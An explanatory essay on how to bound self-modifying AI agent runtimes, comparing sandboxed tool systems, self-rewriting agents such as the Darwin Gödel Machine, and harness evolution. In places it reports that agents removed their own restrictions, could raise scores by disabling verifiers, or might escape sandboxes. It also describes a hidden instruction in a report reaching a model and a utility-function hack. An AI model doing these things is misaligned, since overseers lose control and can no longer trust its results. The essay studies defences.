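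*Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition* (Garralda-Barrio, 2026) proposes admitting a tool only after it has proved useful. For example, an agent that keeps receiving data in inconsistent formats might write a script to tidy it. The runtime would test the script, trace what it did and compare it with alternatives. If the script kept working, it would move from experimental to validated, then trusted and finally canonical, meaning the standard tool for the job. If it began to fail, the runtime would revise or retire it.

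Each change to the runtime comes with a short contract that states:

- which component it changes;
- which failure it should fix;
- what improvement to expect;
- what must stay the same;
- which test could show that it doesn't work;
- when to roll it back.

This would be a good form for any draft that goes to a gate. Requiring the draft to name a test that could prove the change wrong is especially useful, because it makes a vague promise of improvement less likely to pass.

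To choose between candidates, Garralda-Barrio suggests a weighted score:

F = αQ + βR + γV + δU − λC

Here Q is the quality of the work, R is robustness, V is consistency in validation, U is how reusable the result is, and C is cost. Safety and other constraints apply separately. The paper does not specify the weights, which matter because a high enough weight on quality would favour a script that does very well on ordinary data but breaks on unusual data.

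Good results don't show what else a tool can do. The tidying script could pass every test and also copy the data to another server. The paper calls for constraints and traces but doesn't specify a mechanism like L3M's tokens that would make the copying impossible. It also allows changes to the evaluators and benchmark definitions, which bounded self-adjustment forbids.

Garralda-Barrio presents the framework as conceptual and reports no large-scale test of it.

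### What each design bounds

| Design | What the agent can add or change | What the design limits | When the main check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3M | Sealed programs | The kinds of effect a program can have and the resources it can reach | When the program loads, and again at each operation |
| Agent libOS | Skills, tools and helper agents | Operations on resources and where data may go | At each operation |
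| Garralda-Barrio's framework | Prompts, workflows, tools and evaluators | Which changes stay in use, based on their results | Before the runtime reuses a change |

L3M and Agent libOS limit the harm a tool can do, regardless of its quality. Garralda-Barrio's framework is meant to remove bad tools, but it doesn't cap what a tool can do. A designer who wants agents to write their own tools needs both. The replay tests described earlier could provide evidence of a tool's quality, while tokens or checks at each operation limit what it can do.

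The fixed part also needs an accurate description. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) applies the same idea to robots, whose skills can change while limits on speed and movement stay fixed. One of its checks is labeled "force limit", which the paper calls a misnomer left over from the configuration file. An auditor who read only that file could wrongly conclude that the robot's force was limited.

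### A summarising tool for one folder

Suppose an agent can read a folder called `reports` but can't write files or use the network. The folder holds 40 monthly reports of about 3,000 tokens each. To answer questions about delays without reading all 120,000 tokens, the agent writes a tool:

```
tool: summarise_reports
effects: read files

function run(tokens):
    for file in list(tokens.files, "reports"):
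        text = read(tokens.files, file)
        output(title(text), first_paragraph(text), count(text, "delay"))
```

If each entry takes 100 tokens, the model now reads 4,000 tokens and writes its summary from them. The tool can't write the summary itself because L3M's rules don't allow a program to call the model.

The rules would handle other things the tool might try as follows:

| What the tool tries | What happens |
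|---|---|
| Read `reports/march.txt` | It works |
| Read `../salaries.csv`, outside the folder | The path check refuses it |
| Follow a link from `reports` to another folder | The code that opens files refuses it |
| Save the summary to a file | The tool doesn't compile, because it declares only reading |
| Declare writing as well, then save the summary | L3M doesn't offer the tool, because the agent has no token for writing |
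| Send the summary to a website | The tool fails in the same two ways |

The example agent is more restricted than a real L3M agent, which can always write in its own workspace. In a real agent, a tool that declared writing could save the summary there.

In Agent libOS, a version of the tool that tried to send the summary to a website could load, but the request would fail when the tool ran. In Garralda-Barrio's framework, the tool could advance if its summaries were good, and the underlying runtime would determine whether it could also send them somewhere.

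These limits don't make the summaries accurate. A report might describe a serious delay without using the word "delay", and the tool would count zero. If the first paragraph of the March report contains a hidden instruction, the tool will copy it into the model's context every time it runs. Because the model can access only one folder, it can do little with that instruction except give the user a misleading answer.

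That changes if someone later gives the agent a network token. The summarising tool still can't send anything, but the agent can copy its output into a web request. At the next start, L3M could also offer the model a saved program that declares network access, even though it had never offered that program before. A person should therefore review the agent's saved tools before widening a grant.

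## Weighing the bound against what wider self-modification gains

An agent that writes a tool inside L3M or Agent libOS leaves the runtime unchanged. Other research systems let an agent rewrite the runtime itself, and their reported gains are much larger than those from any adjustment of settings. The larger gains came from new code, so the coding agent's five settings couldn't produce them.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

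Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own Python code. It starts with two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The language model inside it never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) runs for 80 rounds, each of which works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
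2. A second model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and promising agents go on to larger tests of up to 200 tasks.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

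where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents already descended directly from it. An agent that solves half its tasks but has nine such descendants gets a weight of 0.050. An untried agent that solves only 20 percent gets 0.047, nearly the same, so the search keeps returning to neglected versions. The ancestors of the best agent include two that scored lower than their own parents. A gate that keeps only improvements would have refused both.

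On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent had given itself a tool for replacing an exact piece of text, a retry when an attempt changed only the tests, and a way to generate several solutions and choose among them. A menu of permitted changes could not have included these until someone had written the code for them.

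One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, more than eleven times the price of testing the coding agent's whole menu. Zhang and colleagues also tried two cheaper versions, at about $10,000 each. The version without the archive reached a final score of 23.0 percent, and the version that kept the archive but had the original agent make every edit reached 39.0 percent. The second version achieved 19 points of the full version's 30-point gain without letting the editor rewrite itself, though each figure seems to come from a single run. A developer could run a fixed editor like this in a laboratory and review its results before any deployed agent used them.

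### Evolving the parts around a fixed model

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent with a single shell tool. Its system, AHE, divides the runtime into seven kinds of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that manages the context and intervenes between calls), skills, helper-agent settings and long-term memory.

In each round, the agent attempts each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice, and a debugging agent summarises what went wrong. Another agent then edits the files and predicts which tasks each edit will fix and which it may break. The next round tests the predictions, and the system reverts edits that didn't work.

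Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. OpenAI's Codex, a runtime designed by people, scored 71.9 percent. To find the source of the gain, Lin and colleagues put one kind of component at a time into the original agent:

| Added to the original agent | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 75.3 percent | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0 percent | +3.3 |
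| Middleware | 71.9 percent | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4 percent | −2.3 |
| Everything | 77.0 percent | +7.3 |

They credit memory, tools and middleware, not the prompt. This counts against narrow allowlists, because prompts are often among the few things an agent can edit under them, as with OpenClaw's. But 2.3 points is only about two of the 89 tasks, so the results for middleware and the prompt are weak evidence. The best single component, memory, consisted of 12 written lessons. A bounded design can permit notes like these if the agent's authority is fixed, so an agent may get much of the gain without being allowed to write code.

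### How far the gains carry over

AHE picked its best version by its score on the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits. On SWE-bench, that version solved 75.6 percent of the 500 tasks, compared with 75.2 percent for the original agent, a difference of two tasks. It also used 12 percent fewer tokens. With models from three other companies, it gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points, but those gains were measured on the tasks used to evolve it.

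Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, reran AHE's loop with separate tasks for each stage. They evolved the runtime on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 more and tested it on 34 used in neither step. The average success rate across three models was 63.2 percent both before and after the runtime evolved. However, they ran a shorter version of the loop and switched off the part that imports ideas from public sources, and with only 34 test tasks, they could have missed a gain of a few points.

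Their comparison with simply repeating the task may matter more to a designer. When no method could see the test results, making five independent attempts and letting the model pick one raised the average from 68.2 to 72.3 percent. Evolving the runtime with a similar budget gave 67.4 percent. A bounded list can easily include the number of attempts, so a designer should try repeated attempts before allowing new code.

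Later work has tried to fix the overfitting. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks, so it mixes tasks from five benchmarks in each round. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on new benchmarks after its system learned from 300 recorded runs. The system learns triggers paired with diagnostic advice, which is closer to a rule than to free rewriting. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) reports that a family of specialised runtimes does better on unseen tasks than one runtime evolved for everything. A designer could test such a family and offer its members on a menu.

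The DGM's improvements carried over better. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the original. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. With either of two other models, it gained little more than one point on Polyglot. A mature runtime probably has less to gain, because the DGM's starting agent was crude and had to overwrite a whole file to change one line. OpenHands, an agent built by people, solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks.

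The best evidence for wider freedom comes from games. Wang and colleagues tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to discover the rules. They let the agent revise its runtime for each game as it played:

| What the agent could change | Score with Claude Opus 4.8 | Score with GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

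The agents wrote tools to compare successive screens and mark routes, which helped much more than memory could. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the games give detailed feedback and a mistake harms nobody. The advantage may also shrink with better models, since the memory-only runtime's developers report perfect scores on the same games with Claude Opus 5. Still, there is a good case for letting an agent write its own tools in a sandbox when it is exploring a new simulator.

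### What these systems keep out of reach

AHE makes its verifier, execution records and model settings read-only. Lin and colleagues explain that the agent could otherwise raise its score by disabling the verifier, switching models or increasing its reasoning budget. The coding agent's list is almost the reverse, since it permits changes to model and effort but no new code. Both designs prevent the agent from changing its evaluator.

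The DGM can't edit the rules for keeping agents in the archive or choosing parents, and everything runs in a sandbox with time limits. Self-rewriting agents have sometimes removed their own restrictions, even when told to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the evolved agents for real development work.

*Scale and Selection* (2026), which evolves the runtime of a robot agent, freezes the model, simulator, tasks, success detectors and evaluation controls. It also hides results on unseen tasks from the editing agent. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) lets agents edit prompts, tools and execution logic, but not interfaces or the execution environment. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the agent in its task prompt not to modify tests or evaluation code, but that instruction by itself would not prevent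 the agent from modifying them.

*Hyperagents* (2026) loosens one of the DGM's limits by letting an agent rewrite the procedure that generates its later versions. An auditor can then no longer assume that the agent will produce next month's changes the same way it produced this month's.

### What an unnoticed bad change costs

AHE's editing agent predicted 51.4 percent of the tasks its changes fixed, but only 11.1 percent of the tasks they broke. On a benchmark, the next round reveals the breakages the agent didn't predict. A deployed agent rarely gets the same task twice or has an answer key to check against, so a similar fault could last for months.

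A change can also make an agent less safe while its work improves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that learned only from stored experience of harmless tasks, measuring the success rate of attacks every 20 steps. The rate rose quickly, and no model returned to its original level of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined cumulatively in models that trained themselves. A bounded list of changes rules out retraining but may let an agent keep notes, in which case the designer should repeat the safety tests as well as the task tests.

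Suppose widening the list would help the coding agent complete 3 percent more of its 12,000 tasks a year. If each extra task is worth $20, the benefit is $7,200. If the wider list also adds a 2 percent yearly chance of an unnoticed change that costs $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000, and widening isn't worthwhile. If a tighter sandbox limits the damage to $50,000, the expected loss falls to $1,000, and widening becomes worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but they show why it often makes sense to reduce an agent's authority before giving it more freedom to change itself.

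### Relying on proof

A list refuses some changes that would help. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), accepts every rewrite it can prove beneficial. It begins with a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go, and with axioms describing its hardware, its own code and what it knows of its environment. A part called the proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

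expected utility after rewriting now > expected utility after leaving the program as it is

When the proof searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may also replace the searcher. Leaving the program alone would let the search continue, so a rewrite proven better than that is also better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

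The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. For a runtime built on a language model, this excludes nearly everything, because nobody can prove that a new search tool will help the model fix more bugs. The proof also covers only what the utility function measures. If the function counts completed tasks but not leaked files, a rewrite that leaks files can have a valid proof.

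The DGM replaces the proof with benchmark tests. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) identifies a problem with judging rewrites on finite evidence. A change that raises the measured score may also enlarge the set of programs the agent can become. If that set keeps growing, good scores may eventually stop predicting good performance on new tasks.

A short menu limits this problem. If a designer tests N configurations on the same n independent tasks, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured success rate is within

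√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 960 configurations, 2,000 tasks and δ = 5 percent, the margin is about five percentage points. The formula gives no guarantee when N is unlimited, as it is for an agent that can write any code.

### Relying on the agent's motives

An agent might also be able to change anything but not want to make harmful changes. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. He also expected almost all of them to protect their goals from modification, because a future version with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. For example, an agent trying to win at chess has a reason to improve its search but no reason to stop caring about winning. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their goals. Goal protection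 also doesn't help if the original goal is wrong, since the agent would protect that too.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use next. The freedom to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges that future by its current utility function.

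Their example is a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent normally earns an average of 0.5 per move, and each later move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, playing on is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Under the new function, the future would be worth 10, so an agent that judges by its future function makes the change. An agent that judges by its current function predicts that it would stop trying to win after the change. If it would then earn nothing, the change is worth 0, so it keeps its current function.

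*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) described an agent that would choose not to modify its goals. Everitt and colleagues later showed that every optimal policy for the right kind of agent leaves its goals essentially unchanged. They preferred this solution to restricting the agent because they expected a highly intelligent agent to find a way around restrictions. This is a serious objection to a list of permitted changes, which offers no protection if the agent can escape the sandbox or take over the gate.

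But their result assumes perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or discount the future incorrectly. Self-modification can make their performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign an agent that began with the right goals. As an illustration, if each change makes an agent's errors 10 percent larger, 20 changes make them 6.7 times as large.

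Language models have all of these weaknesses to some degree, and nobody can extract a utility function from one to check it. Limiting the model to a list of possible changes requires less of it. In Everitt and colleagues' notation, an agent can choose only policies that have names, and an agent with only one name available can't modify itself at all. The coding agent has 720 names under its joint limit. Its designer must be able to tolerate the worst of the 720, but doesn't have to prove that every choice will be beneficial or trust the agent's reasons.

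### When to widen the list

A designer can treat the list as a default that changes slowly. The following procedure rests on reasoning from the evidence above, since nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Log every refused proposal and estimate what the refusal cost. Review the log on a fixed date, such as once a quarter, and consider an addition only when the same need keeps coming up.
2. Look for a smaller remedy. A person could make the change once by hand, or a developer could add one value to an existing setting.
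3. Reject anything that touches the gate, the list, the logs or the evaluator. If the change adds authority, a person should decide each case.
4. Recalculate the reachable set with the new entry and check every joint limit again.
5. Test the change on tasks that played no part in developing it. Give the current agent the same budget for comparison, and include protected cases and attacks.
6. Require approval from two people, one who knows the agent's work and one who is responsible for security. The agent can supply evidence but has no vote.
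7. Add the entry for 90 days. It lapses unless the same two people renew it using results from real work.

Step 5 should require more evidence when a mistake could do more damage. A new value for the turn limit may need only a few dozen tasks because it is easy to reverse, while new code needs far more. A tester needs about 620 separate tasks for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70 and 77 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number. If the agent keeps offering candidates, the tests also need a lifetime error budget like the one Wu and colleagues use.

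The agent can benefit from most useful discoveries without permission to write code. AHE's middleware, for example, included a check that runs before the agent declares a task finished. The coding agent's developers could evolve such a check in a sandbox, read the code, test it and then freeze it. Adding a sixth setting that turns the check on or off would double the reachable configurations from 720 to 1,440. Running each on 20 tasks would cost $2,880.

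### Pressure after a costly refusal

Refusals create steady pressure to widen the list. Suppose a six-hour job fails because the agent needs 170 turns and the limit is 160. The job's owner can see that the limit caused the failure and will probably ask for a maximum of 320. But nobody can point to the runaway job that the same limit stopped last month before it became expensive. OpenClaw's retreat from its narrow allowlist may have begun with requests like this.

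The list can become unsafe even if each exception is reasonable, because every review carries a small risk of admitting something dangerous. People are also less willing to remove entries than to add them, because someone's work may depend on an old one.

The best protection is a quick way to help the person with the failed job. An operator can raise the limit to 200 for that job alone, under their own name, and the old value returns when the job ends. The request to change the list can then wait for the quarterly review, where reviewers can compare it with the jobs the limit stopped. Any one person should be able to remove an entry immediately, but restoring it should require the full procedure.
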